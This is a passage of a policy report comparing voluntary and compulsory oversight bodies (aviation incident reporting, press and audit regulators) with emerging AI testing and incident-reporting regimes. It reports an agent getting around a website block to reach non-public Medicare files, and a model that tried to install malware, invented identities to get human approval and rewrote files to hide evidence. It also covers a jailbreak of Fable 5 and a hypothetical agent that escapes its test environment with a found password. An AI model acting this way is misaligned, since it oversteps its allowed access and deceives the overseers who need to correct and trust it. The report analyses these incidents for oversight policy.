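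Companies that follow the rules may also remain unhappy with the authority. In September 2026, Churchill Downs, the owner of the Kentucky Derby, asked the FTC to review the authority's governance, transparency and technology controls (Tupikova, 2026, *Churchill Downs Asks the FTC to Investigate Horse Racing's Own Regulator*). This opposition is milder than Louisiana's, because Churchill Downs is complaining to the authority's supervisor, within the system the law created, while Louisiana wants the courts to end that system.

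### Why some companies refused and others obeyed

| | British press scheme | Audit board | Horseracing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Voluntary | Compulsory for auditors of listed companies | Compulsory, but not enforced everywhere |
| Cost of staying out | A costs penalty that never started | Loss of all listed clients | Loss of betting in other states, except in Louisiana |
| What came before | A press complaints body that Leveson found unfit | Self-regulation, discredited by Enron | Separate state rules |
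| Political support | All main parties in 2013, almost gone by 2024 | Overwhelming in 2002, divided by party in 2025 | Opposition from some states |
| Compliance | Large publishers refused | High, with delays in disciplinary cases | 47 tracks under its rules in 2024; Texas outside |
| Buy-in | Mostly small publishers | Limited | Divided |

A scandal seems to make it hard for an industry to defend its old system of oversight without settling who designs the replacement. Leveson had condemned the old press complaints body as thoroughly as the Enron scandal had discredited the auditors' self-regulation, and the publishers agreed to close it. But they replaced it with another body of their own instead of accepting the state's choice.

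The press scheme and the audit board both began with broad political support and later lost much of it. The audit board fared better largely because its powers were already in force, so its opponents had to get a new law through Congress, and they failed in 2025. The press scheme's Section 40 needed a further decision by a minister to take effect, so publishers only had to persuade one government after another to wait. Lasting political support therefore matters less once a body's powers are in force, although a supervisor can still weaken them.

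A government that wants AI companies to join a voluntary body could avoid Britain's mistake by putting a start date for the penalty in the law. Britain's rule on exemplary damages had one and took effect on time. The penalty also shouldn't depend on the existence of an approved body that only companies can build, because they can delay it by building something else. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning could serve the same purpose as IPSO if a government later offered a rival scheme with stricter conditions.

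Compulsion worked best where the law could specify what companies had to provide. Inspectors can ask an audit firm for its files on a particular client, and an AI evaluation body could likewise demand a model, its test results and time with the staff who trained it. It would need less goodwill from the developer, though it should expect some delay. An incident body would gain less from compulsion because it depends more on candour.

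## Who should start an incident reporting system?

An incident reporting body depends on people being candid, but those who know that something went wrong are often the ones who would be blamed. Because a near miss does no damage and hurts no one, they can keep quiet without anyone noticing. A regulator can punish a company for refusing to hand over a model, but not for hiding a near miss that the regulator never finds out about.

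American aviation offers unusually good evidence on this problem, because the government tried two versions of the same scheme within a year. The first failed almost at once, and the second is still running after fifty years.

### Aviation: the same scheme with a different recipient

On 1 December 1974, a TWA jet approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

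The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the rules for pilots and punishes those who break them. In May 1975, it opened a programme to collect reports of unsafe conditions. *FAA History Lesson* (2008), which quotes the agency's chronology, notes that pilots and controllers who reported promptly would escape discipline, except in cases such as accidents, crimes and gross negligence. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, says the agency received no reports in six months, although other accounts imply there were a few.

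*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980) explains why pilots distrusted the FAA. In 1968, the agency began collecting reports of near-collisions under a promise of immunity. It withdrew the promise after about a year, and reports fell so steeply that it abandoned the scheme in 1971. People who had helped the agency study near-collisions also believed it had manipulated or omitted their data.

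The pilots' union told the FAA that the agency could not receive the reports itself. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over a pilot's licence, to run a new Aviation Safety Reporting System from April 1976. The FAA would provide money and immunity, while NASA would set policy and handle the reports. The FAA also asked the main aviation organisations for their support, which they gave after some small changes, including the removal of airline names and aircraft makes and models from the database. An advisory committee from across aviation helped develop the system, and its members became strong advocates for it in their unions, according to *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*.

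When a report arrived, a NASA lawyer or pilot checked whether it described a crime or an accident. If it did, NASA sent it to the Justice Department or the accident investigators with the reporter's name attached. Otherwise, an analyst could phone the reporter for more detail. The analyst then cut off the strip with the reporter's name and deleted anything else that might identify the person. NASA aimed to do this within 72 hours. The reporter got the strip back as proof of having reported, and NASA later destroyed the original report.

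Reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. In its first three months, the system received 1,464 reports and sent out 130 warnings, according to *NASA aviation safety reporting system*. The designers had expected 2,000 reports a year but got more than 5,000. About 70% contained information about human error, including mistakes that people had not admitted to anyone else. In one case, two pilots separately reported that controllers near Las Vegas had directed them to fly at 3,500 feet towards high ground, where the minimum safe altitude was 4,800 feet. NASA told the FAA, which changed the procedure.

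Immunity alone cannot explain this success, because the failed programme of 1975 had offered it too. But the collapse of the near-collision scheme suggests that reporters needed immunity. NASA's involvement probably made the promise of immunity believable, although the stronger anonymity and the unions' endorsement came at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. According to AOPA's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, the FAA has acknowledged that its enforcement role would have discouraged people from trusting the programme.

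Pilots needed to report to a body that could not punish them and that the FAA could not overrule when it wanted a reporter's name. That body did not have to be private or founded by their own industry. NASA, which received the reports, is part of the federal government, just as the FAA is.

### What immunity cost, and how the FAA narrowed it

At first, a single report gave everyone involved in an incident immunity. In March 1979, Langhorne Bond, the head of the FAA, proposed ending this immunity while keeping reporters anonymous. He complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule. In 1976 and 1977, the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots and dropped another 116, about a quarter of the total, because of the immunity.

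This was a real drawback, but Bond probably exaggerated it. A congressman who examined the dropped cases found that 28% had failed because the FAA did not ask NASA about them in time. Pilots' groups also suspected Bond's motives, because NASA's data had recently contradicted the FAA's figures on near-collisions. This is another reason to keep an incident body separate from the regulator, since the body will uncover some of the regulator's own failures.

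After protests and a congressional hearing, the two sides compromised. The FAA would continue its investigations and could still find that a pilot had broken a rule, but it would not penalize a pilot who had filed a report within ten days and had no earlier violation. It also adopted a regulation barring it from using the reports themselves as evidence, except those about crimes and accidents. The terms are similar today, but according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the violation must have been inadvertent and the pilot needs a clean record for only the previous five years.

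People kept reporting after immunity was narrowed. They filed about 32,000 reports a year by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997), and 106,087 in 2023. By April 2026, the total had passed 2.3 million. Some of the growth may come from online forms and from airlines' own programmes, which now send reports to NASA electronically.

These numbers show that people trust the system, but they don't measure how much safer it has made flying. NASA cannot order anyone to fix a hazard. In January 2025, an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington. *Testimony of Bryan Bedford, FAA Administrator*, given to the Senate, describes the problem as a failure to act on data, not a lack of it. An incident body therefore also needs someone with authority who is obliged to respond to its warnings.

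### Cybersecurity: companies share first, then Congress compels

In cybersecurity, by contrast, companies set up the reporting systems. In the late 1990s, the US government encouraged important industries to create their own centres for sharing information about attacks, and banks founded one of the first in 1999. Such a centre can quickly warn one bank about an attack on another. But companies decide whether to join and what to share, so outsiders can't tell how much they leave out.

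In 2020, investigators discovered that hackers had entered government agencies' networks through software from SolarWinds. In 2021, an attack with ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, shut down the Colonial fuel pipeline. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) links these attacks to the decision to replace voluntary reporting with a legal duty. The law, which Congress passed in 2022, will require companies in critical industries to report serious incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours.

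The duty to report cyber incidents under CIRCIA could not begin until CISA had written detailed rules. Its draft of April 2024 covered about 316,000 organisations in 16 sectors, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. Many commenters wanted a narrower scope, less work and a better fit with other federal reporting rules. CISA missed its legal deadline of October 2025 and then its own target of September 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that on 10 November 2026 the White House was still reviewing the rule and only federal civilian agencies had to report. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* expected the rule to take effect in early 2027, almost five years after Congress acted.

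A law on AI incidents need not take as long, because it would cover a handful of developers instead of 316,000 organisations. A legislature could also put the main definitions and a start date in the statute itself. But AI incidents may be harder to define. Security staff broadly agree on what a break-in is, but developers may disagree about whether an agent has made an error or acted against its instructions.

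Once the cyber rule takes effect, companies will have to report only incidents that actually endanger information or systems and do substantial damage. They will not have to report an attack they stop at the last moment, so the voluntary centres will still be needed for near misses. CISA also accepts voluntary reports and can protect them from public disclosure.

### What AI developers have to report

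AI has both kinds of channel in an early form. Frontier developers can exchange information about threats and weaknesses through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry group that Thomas wants to turn into a regulator. Much like a sharing centre for banks, it lets a member warn its competitors without telling the public, but outsiders cannot see what the member left out, and a developer outside the group may miss the warning. The Standards Authority for Frontier AI, the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning, is also meant to have incident rules.

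California and New York have passed laws that require AI incident reports. Congress has not, though Tam, a lawyer at Baker McKenzie, describes several bipartisan bills that would require them. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect in January 2027 and allows 72 hours.

The shorter limit is better for warning others, but after three days a company may know little about what caused the incident. With 15 days, it can investigate properly, but other developers run the same risk in the meantime without knowing it. The federal cyber rule is a sensible compromise because companies report quickly and then send updates as they learn more. Under any of these rules, a company that monitors its models poorly may not discover an incident, and so cannot report it, for months. A reporting duty without a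 duty to monitor therefore puts careful developers at a disadvantage.

### The agent in the Australian health website

On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI test, an agent looking up public spending on medicines requested information from a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. When the site blocked the request, the agent got around the block and reached files that were not public. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that the files contained aggregate statistics and internal file names, and that OpenAI found no evidence of access to patient records.

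OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August, while reviewing its models' behaviour after the Hugging Face break-in. It informed the Australian government on 10 September, twelve weeks after the intrusion, by emailing a public mailbox for security disclosures. The company said it had spent the time since the discovery "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile* reports that the email took a few more days to reach Australia's cyber security centre. The deputy prime minister had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the email, but the government had received no formal notice by then.

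Voluntary reporting worked in the limited sense that OpenAI reported an intrusion the Australian government apparently had not noticed. But the company started looking only after another incident made headlines, and it alone decided when to report and to whom. If it had said nothing, Australia might never have found out. We can't tell from one disclosure how many similar cases other developers have kept quiet about or never looked for.

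A deadline would have shortened only part of the delay. A 72-hour limit starting at discovery would have run out by 3 September at the latest, so OpenAI would have missed it. A 15-day limit would have expired between mid-August and mid-September, depending on the day of discovery, so the email might have been on time. Neither limit would have helped OpenAI notice the intrusion between June and August. The last few days were lost because nobody had agreed where such a message should go. A government can fix that by naming one office and keeping someone on duty there.

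The American state laws would probably not have helped Australia much. The intrusion seems to have done too little harm to meet California's definition, and reports under that law go to state officials, not the website's owner. A national law would need to require notice to the victim as well as the regulator.

In November, the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review of the incident. According to Piper Alderman, one is to consider making reports mandatory, with a fixed deadline, which would cover misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents caused by agents. Another is to explore protections for those who report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities, similar to Australia's existing limits on how agencies may use what a company tells them about a cyberattack. The government planned to introduce its legislation in 2027, along with a new regulator.

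OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament in October that they would welcome a law requiring them to report breaches by their agents, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Their support is plausible, although it is easy to offer before anyone has drafted the law. A company that reports alone gets bad publicity that its competitors avoid by staying silent, and requiring every company to report removes that disadvantage.

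The review also recommended looking at a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model, which could make companies less candid. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies making timely reports can expect some protection from penalties, but that the government had not yet said how much. If the new regulator collects the reports, imposes the fines and helps to build criminal cases, AI companies will have the same reason for caution as pilots had in 1975.

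### One near miss under three systems

Suppose a developer is testing an agent overnight. The agent finds a password in a file, logs in to a supplier's server and copies a harmless document. An engineer notices after twenty minutes and cuts the connection, but the supplier never finds out. The agent got out of the test environment because of a fault in a testing tool that other developers also use. The engineer took twenty minutes to notice because the team, rushing to release the model, had muted an alarm that kept going off.

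| | Voluntary and confidential | Mandatory | Both channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | The engineer, if they trust the body and take the trouble | The company, if the law covers break-ins that do no harm | The company sends a short notice, and the engineer can report separately |
| What the body learns | The faulty tool, the muted alarm and the rush to release | The company's name, the date, the supplier and the repair | All of this, if both reports arrive |
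| What is lost | A regulator's check on the repair, or everything if the engineer stays silent | Probably the alarm and the rush, or everything if the law requires harm | Some candour, if the engineer fears that officials will match the two reports |

Under the confidential system, the body can warn every developer about the tool within days. But it has promised not to identify the company, so it may be unable to tell the supplier that its password is exposed. It also can't measure how often such incidents happen, because the engineers who report may differ from those who don't.

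Under the mandatory system, the supplier gets a warning if the law requires one, and a regulator can return a month later to check the repair. But the company's lawyers will review the notice before it goes out, and they have good reason to describe the faulty tool, which somebody else made, and omit the muted alarm because a court might call it negligence. Other developers would then repair the tool but keep muting their alarms.

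With both channels, the regulator can investigate the company using the notice and its own inquiries, but cannot use the engineer's account. American aviation has worked roughly this way since 1979. Accidents go to investigators by law, near misses go to NASA, and the FAA can pursue a violation with evidence from other sources. Running two channels costs more, and companies will argue about which incidents belong in which. Even so, using both has the smallest downside in this example, because if one channel fails, the other remains.

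### Where the aviation model needs changing

NASA could protect a pilot by removing the pilot's name from a report because there were thousands of other pilots. AI has so few frontier developers that any expert may be able to identify the company from a technical description of an incident. Removing enough detail to hide the company's identity could make the report useless. An AI body would have to rely less on anonymity and more on a legal rule against using the report as evidence.

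Pilots also gained from reporting, because it protected them from having the FAA suspend their licences. AI engineers have no licence to lose and are more likely to fear their employer, so immunity from a regulator would do little to encourage reporting without protection against dismissal. Aviation companies have needed reassurance too. According to AVweb's *FAA Shields Voluntary Safety Reports*, in October 2026 the FAA exempted safety information that companies share through a joint industry and government team from most public requests, unless it concerns possible crimes or reckless conduct.

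Developers can start exchanging warnings without waiting for a law, and they can promise not to dismiss their own staff for honest reports. But an industry body cannot promise that the state will not prosecute, or stop a court from demanding its files. Only a government can give reporters that protection, so it has to be involved from the start if the system is to collect more than companies would already tell each other. The government should choose an office with no power to fine AI companies to receive the confidential reports, and should settle the terms with developers and their engineers before reporting begins. The FAA negotiated with the pilots' organisations only after its first programme had failed.

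## How have governments that built AI testing bodies first obtained access to models?

Britain and the United States announced their AI evaluation bodies in November 2023, before any law required companies to cooperate, so both had to ask companies for access to their models. The European Union first wrote companies' duties into law, then worked out the details with them. Illinois and Australia also started with duties, but neither had brought them into force by December 2026.

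We can judge how committed the companies were to testing by how much access they gave testers, whether they gave it before release, and whether they renewed their agreements. How they acted after a government changed its policy is even better evidence, because their original reasons for cooperating may no longer have applied.

### Britain: testing by invitation

The British institute began as a taskforce in April 2023. The government gave it about £100 million and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November, as Araujo and colleagues recount. At a summit the government hosted the same month, several companies promised to let governments evaluate their models, according to the trade association techUK (2024). The institute kept its detailed results and methods private so nobody could use them to manipulate the tests.

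The promise did not settle when the institute would get access to a model. In April 2024, Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta had not yet let the institute test their next models before release.

Companies later gave the institute much more access. By April 2026 it had been renamed the AI Security Institute and had agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic and others, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026). Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* says the institute's researchers remove many of the restrictions found in public versions of a model before giving it hard tasks. In one test, Anthropic's Mythos model tried to install malicious software, invented identities to persuade people to approve its actions, and rewrote files to hide the evidence. The researchers stopped it after about an hour.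 Testers who had only the public version might well have missed this behavior.

The AI Security Institute could not legally force developers to give it access to their models, so it had to be useful to them. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release. It also gives away its testing software, Inspect, which the American institute and several independent evaluators use. The institute points out that a state body can also draw on knowledge of national security threats that a company lacks. A developer that refused to take part would lose some free expert help.

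On 12 October 2026, the AI Security Institute said it was "not seeking to mandate requirements" for developers. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) proposed instead to work with them on good practice that could later inform formal standards. This probably helps keep the companies' goodwill, but it leaves the institute with no recourse if they refuse to cooperate.

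In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed the lack of a legal power to obtain models among ten gaps in British AI policy. It also raised the problem of disagreements between the institute and a company over whether a model is safe, in which the company currently decides.

### The United States: agreements that outlasted a president

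The American institute was smaller, with $10 million and around a dozen staff in 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it that year. In June 2025, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, presented the change as a move away from regulation. Its work stayed largely the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. CAISI kept testing whether models could help with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons.

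In May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its two older agreements. It had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supplied versions with safeguards reduced or removed, and the agreements allowed testing in classified facilities. Microsoft made a similar agreement with the British institute at the same time, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

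The companies' renewal of the agreements is stronger evidence of buy-in than their signing in 2024, because the government that founded the institute had since lost office and its successor had removed the word "safety" from its name. But the companies may also have been responding to the threat of compulsory testing. The day before the announcement, the press reported that the White House was considering mandatory review of models before release.

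The institute has been less stable than its agreements. Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as its head in 2026 before the administration pushed him out. White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to Anthropic. That autumn, after the president ordered officials to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", the institute became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

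In October, the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing agency to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). By November, the agency had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company that agreed to show its models to a technical agency may be less willing to show them to the president's staff.

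### The order of June 2026

President Trump planned to sign an order on AI testing on 21 May but withdrew it because he worried it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* (2026). He signed a similar order on 2 June.

The White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with developers. A company could give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, which the company and the government would choose together. The order covers only models with advanced cyber capabilities. The director of the National Security Agency, which runs American signals intelligence, uses a classified test to decide which models qualify. The order says that it does not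 authorise any compulsory licence or clearance for new models.

Breaking Defense (2026) points out that a company can decline the review but not the NSA's assessment, and that the agency may not tell the company about the assessment. The order imposes no duties based on the resulting label. Still, a developer that declined a review after the NSA had found its model dangerous would take a considerable political risk.

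Officials presented their draft framework to a handful of large companies at the White House on 4 August, and those companies agreed to it, according to Fortune (2026). Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration did not plan to publish the framework. Smaller developers therefore could not find out where the threshold lay or who would count as a trusted partner.

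By then, the government had already restricted two companies' models without any framework.

### How Anthropic had to switch off Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, a week after the order. It released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners for defensive security work. In the weeks before Fable's release, the American government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get past its safeguards.

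On 12 June, the US government sent Anthropic a letter ordering it to cut off both models from every foreign national, including those living in the United States and the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

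The concern was a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had gotten Fable to find several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic said that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tried could produce the same code. If that is right, the order removed little danger. But nearly all the public evidence comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in playing the problem down.

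Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted in June that the government had published neither the order nor its legal basis. The most likely basis was a 2018 law on export controls, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had regularly used such letters to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China, but never to bar all foreigners from a product already on sale.

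Over the next two weeks, Anthropic worked with officials and trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless coding requests more often. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, considered both extremely strong. The government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

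Anthropic also made four commitments, set out in its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It would give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working beside the testers. It would also quickly report serious jailbreaks and misuse, set aside computing power and teams for joint research, and help write a voluntary industry standard. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* treats the company's security commitments as the condition for lifting the controls. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick said the two weeks had ensured the model's "alignment" with American interests, and calls the result a "fragile truce".

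### How OpenAI came to limit its launch

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the American government had asked a company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI had thought it might need to stagger the release, but it had not expected to release the model to only around 20 partners on 26 June, or to need government approval for each one, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

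OpenAI agreed without an export order forcing it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that a limited release was the best path to a wide one, according to The Information. Publicly, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) objected that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept good tools from users and from people defending computer systems.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. The company released the model widely on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cites a source who said the administration had approved the release, and a White House official who replied that no such permission was "required or granted" and that the timing was up to the company. The official was right that the June order created no licence, but OpenAI had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best model and could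 not safely assume it was free to refuse.

### What the pressure did to cooperation

In the short run, the government got more than it had before. Anthropic promised it earlier access and computing power. Altman said OpenAI had made "many changes" during talks with the government, but did not name them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made 'many changes' during talks with U.S.*). Both companies kept working with CAISI.

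These gains are probably smaller than they look. Anthropic says its commitments partly describe nearly two years of existing work with the government, and all five companies had testing agreements before June. The 2 June order, issued before either restriction, had also given them reason to expect closer review.

The restrictions may also have made voluntary testing less attractive. Companies let outsiders test a model early partly to avoid trouble after the launch. Anthropic had allowed this for weeks and OpenAI for a month, yet both were unpleasantly surprised by the government's reaction. If early testing doesn't make that reaction more predictable, the next developer has less reason to offer it.

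Fear of unequal treatment makes this worse. Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to relax its limits on autonomous weapons. Just Security reported speculation that the export order was meant to single out Anthropic. There may have been a real security concern, but the reasons were secret, so outsiders could not check. Companies will be less frank with testers if they suspect that the government could use a technical finding as a pretext in an unrelated dispute.

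Both companies still supported a role for government. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe models, but under a statute and through a transparent process based on technical facts. Altman called government testing good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". The shock also seems to have increased the industry's interest in a permanent body. Demis Hassabis published his plan for one about two weeks after Fable's return, and TechCentral reported that the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed it within a day.

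The government's disorderly use of its power therefore made companies want rules, at least for a time. But TechCentral also quotes the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, which warned that the export order had become "a standing policy tool" that could be used against any inconvenient company. Creating a standards body would not end the government's power to issue such orders. While that power exists, we can't easily tell whether an American developer submits to testing because it accepts the tests or because it fears another order.

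### When Washington told companies to keep models from Britain

The British institute lost access to new models in September 2026, after the White House asked developers to withhold them until American agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite press reports of the request, say the institute regained access after 17 days.

British ministers never confirmed a general loss of access, but the institute said in a letter that month that Anthropic had made clear no organisation outside the United States had its Mythos 5.1 model. In October, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but did not list them all. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him saying that a country relying on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about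 the permanence of any outcome".

The companies apparently yielded to the government that had recently shown it could shut down their products, though they had no dispute with the British testers. An institute abroad that relies on voluntary access therefore needs consent from both the developer and the developer's home government.

A British law on access would only partly help. Parliament could require companies to submit a model before selling it in Britain, but if Washington ordered an American company not to comply, the company would have to break one government's rules or keep the model off the British market. The law would give Britain more leverage if the company valued British customers more than Washington's reviewers valued a quick launch.

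### The European Union: legal duties and a voluntary code

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date when the AI Office, part of the European Commission, would start enforcing them. Araujo and colleagues point out that the office has a much stronger mandate than the early institutes, because it regulates AI companies as well as evaluating their models.

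The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself, with access to its source code if necessary. It can require a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. For breaches, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The British and American institutes have none of these powers.

Companies still contributed to the details. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with comments from developers, academics and campaigners, and the Commission received the final text in July 2025. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing is voluntary and gives a company a simpler way to show that it obeys the Act. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does.

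OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

Meta's refusal did less damage than the British newspapers' refusal to join an approved regulator, because the underlying duties applied to Meta anyway. A company may also resist a code that a regulator will use to judge it but still accept safety commitments it writes itself. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that twenty companies promised, at or after a 2024 summit in Seoul, to publish policies on the dangers of their most advanced models, and that twelve, including Meta, had done so by the end of 2025.

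The signatures are modest evidence that companies support the code, since those that refused to sign still had to follow the law. A better test will be how companies respond when the AI Office asks for something they do not want to give, such as access to a model's internal workings or a delay before launch. As of December 2026, the office had held its enforcement powers for only four months.

### Illinois and Australia: duties before the testers are ready

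Under a law of July 2026, Illinois will require large frontier developers to have annual independent audits from 2028, without having first built a public body to test their models. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), describes the law as the first of its kind in any state.

The delay gives private auditors time to hire people and try out their methods. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that California created a process for validating AI auditors in October 2026, which may help. Developers may not object much to the Illinois duty, since six of them promised outside audits in the White House accord that September. It is less clear what the auditors will examine, and an audit of procedures alone could achieve as little as the chemical industry's certificates did.

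Australia's planned law goes further. Frontier developers would have to report incidents and allow independent evaluation, but also secure their models, manage serious risks, publish their safety frameworks and keep up with new standards. The new regulator would enforce these duties, while the existing Australian AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise, as Piper Alderman explains.

This separation resembles the one between NASA and the FAA, but it would encourage less candour if the institute had to pass on everything it learned.

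The companies have not yet had to accept anything specific. Australia's government still has to decide whether to define a frontier developer by computing power, capability or revenue, and how to give evaluators meaningful access without exposing trade secrets. The reporting duty that OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed is much easier for them to accept than giving a tester the legal right to inspect an unreleased model. Australia faces the same difficulty as Britain, because a developer could respond to a demanding test by launching later there or not at all.

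### How deep the cooperation goes

| Route | What companies have given | When testers see the model | Pressure on companies | Conduct after political change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Models with many restrictions removed | Often before release | Very little from Britain | Access interrupted for 17 days at Washington's request |
| United States, before June 2026 | Models with safeguards reduced or removed; classified testing | Before and after release | Little at first, then talk of compulsory review | OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated under a new president |
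| United States, since June 2026 | Promises of earlier access, staff and computing power | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Export controls and informal requests | No change of government yet |
| European Union | Most large developers signed the code; Meta refused | When the AI Office uses its powers | Fines and possible withdrawal of a model | Enforcement too recent to judge |
| Illinois | Nothing under the law yet | Annual audits from 2028 | Legal duty | None yet |
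| Australia | Nothing under the plan yet | Undecided | Planned penalties | None yet |

Both voluntary institutes got deep access even though they couldn't compel companies to provide it. Several companies gave them versions of models with weaker safeguards, which are more dangerous if they leak and more likely to produce embarrassing results. A company that wanted only a good reputation could have offered the public version a few days before launch. The access they gave supports the view that a government can go first and win real cooperation if its testers are good enough.

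Outsiders know little about how binding that cooperation is, because the main American agreements and the August framework are unpublished. They don't know whether a company can withhold a particular model, how many days the testers normally get or how easily either side can leave. They can't compare the 2024 agreements with the renegotiated ones, so a renewal that looks like lasting commitment may have come with weaker terms. They also can't tell from CAISI's total of more than 40 evaluations how many took place early enough to change a model, or whether any delayed a release.

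Some secrecy is justified, since publishing a test for weapons knowledge could help a developer train its model to pass, or help someone looking for that knowledge. Governments could keep the tests secret but publish the notice period, the grounds for refusing a test and the rules for ending an agreement, which carry no such risk. Other developers would then know the terms before joining.

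## How far have AI companies got in building a body of their own?

American AI companies have made joint safety promises since 2023, but in early December 2026 they had no joint body that could test a model or penalise a member. They had an industry forum, an accord with the White House and a plan for a standards authority. That plan grew out of a proposal for a body with government backing, so it is doubtful that the companies wanted to go first.

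### Promises meant to last until a law

In July 2023, seven companies agreed on voluntary safety commitments with the Biden White House. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list them as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders try to provoke dangerous behaviour from new models, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) limits the promises about particular models to those more powerful overall than GPT-4 and all other models released by then.

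The companies intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. They set no date for this, and more than three years later Congress had still not passed such a law. O'Brien and Miller, who reported on the announcement, noted that some of the commitments called for outside oversight without saying who would do the audits or hold companies to account.

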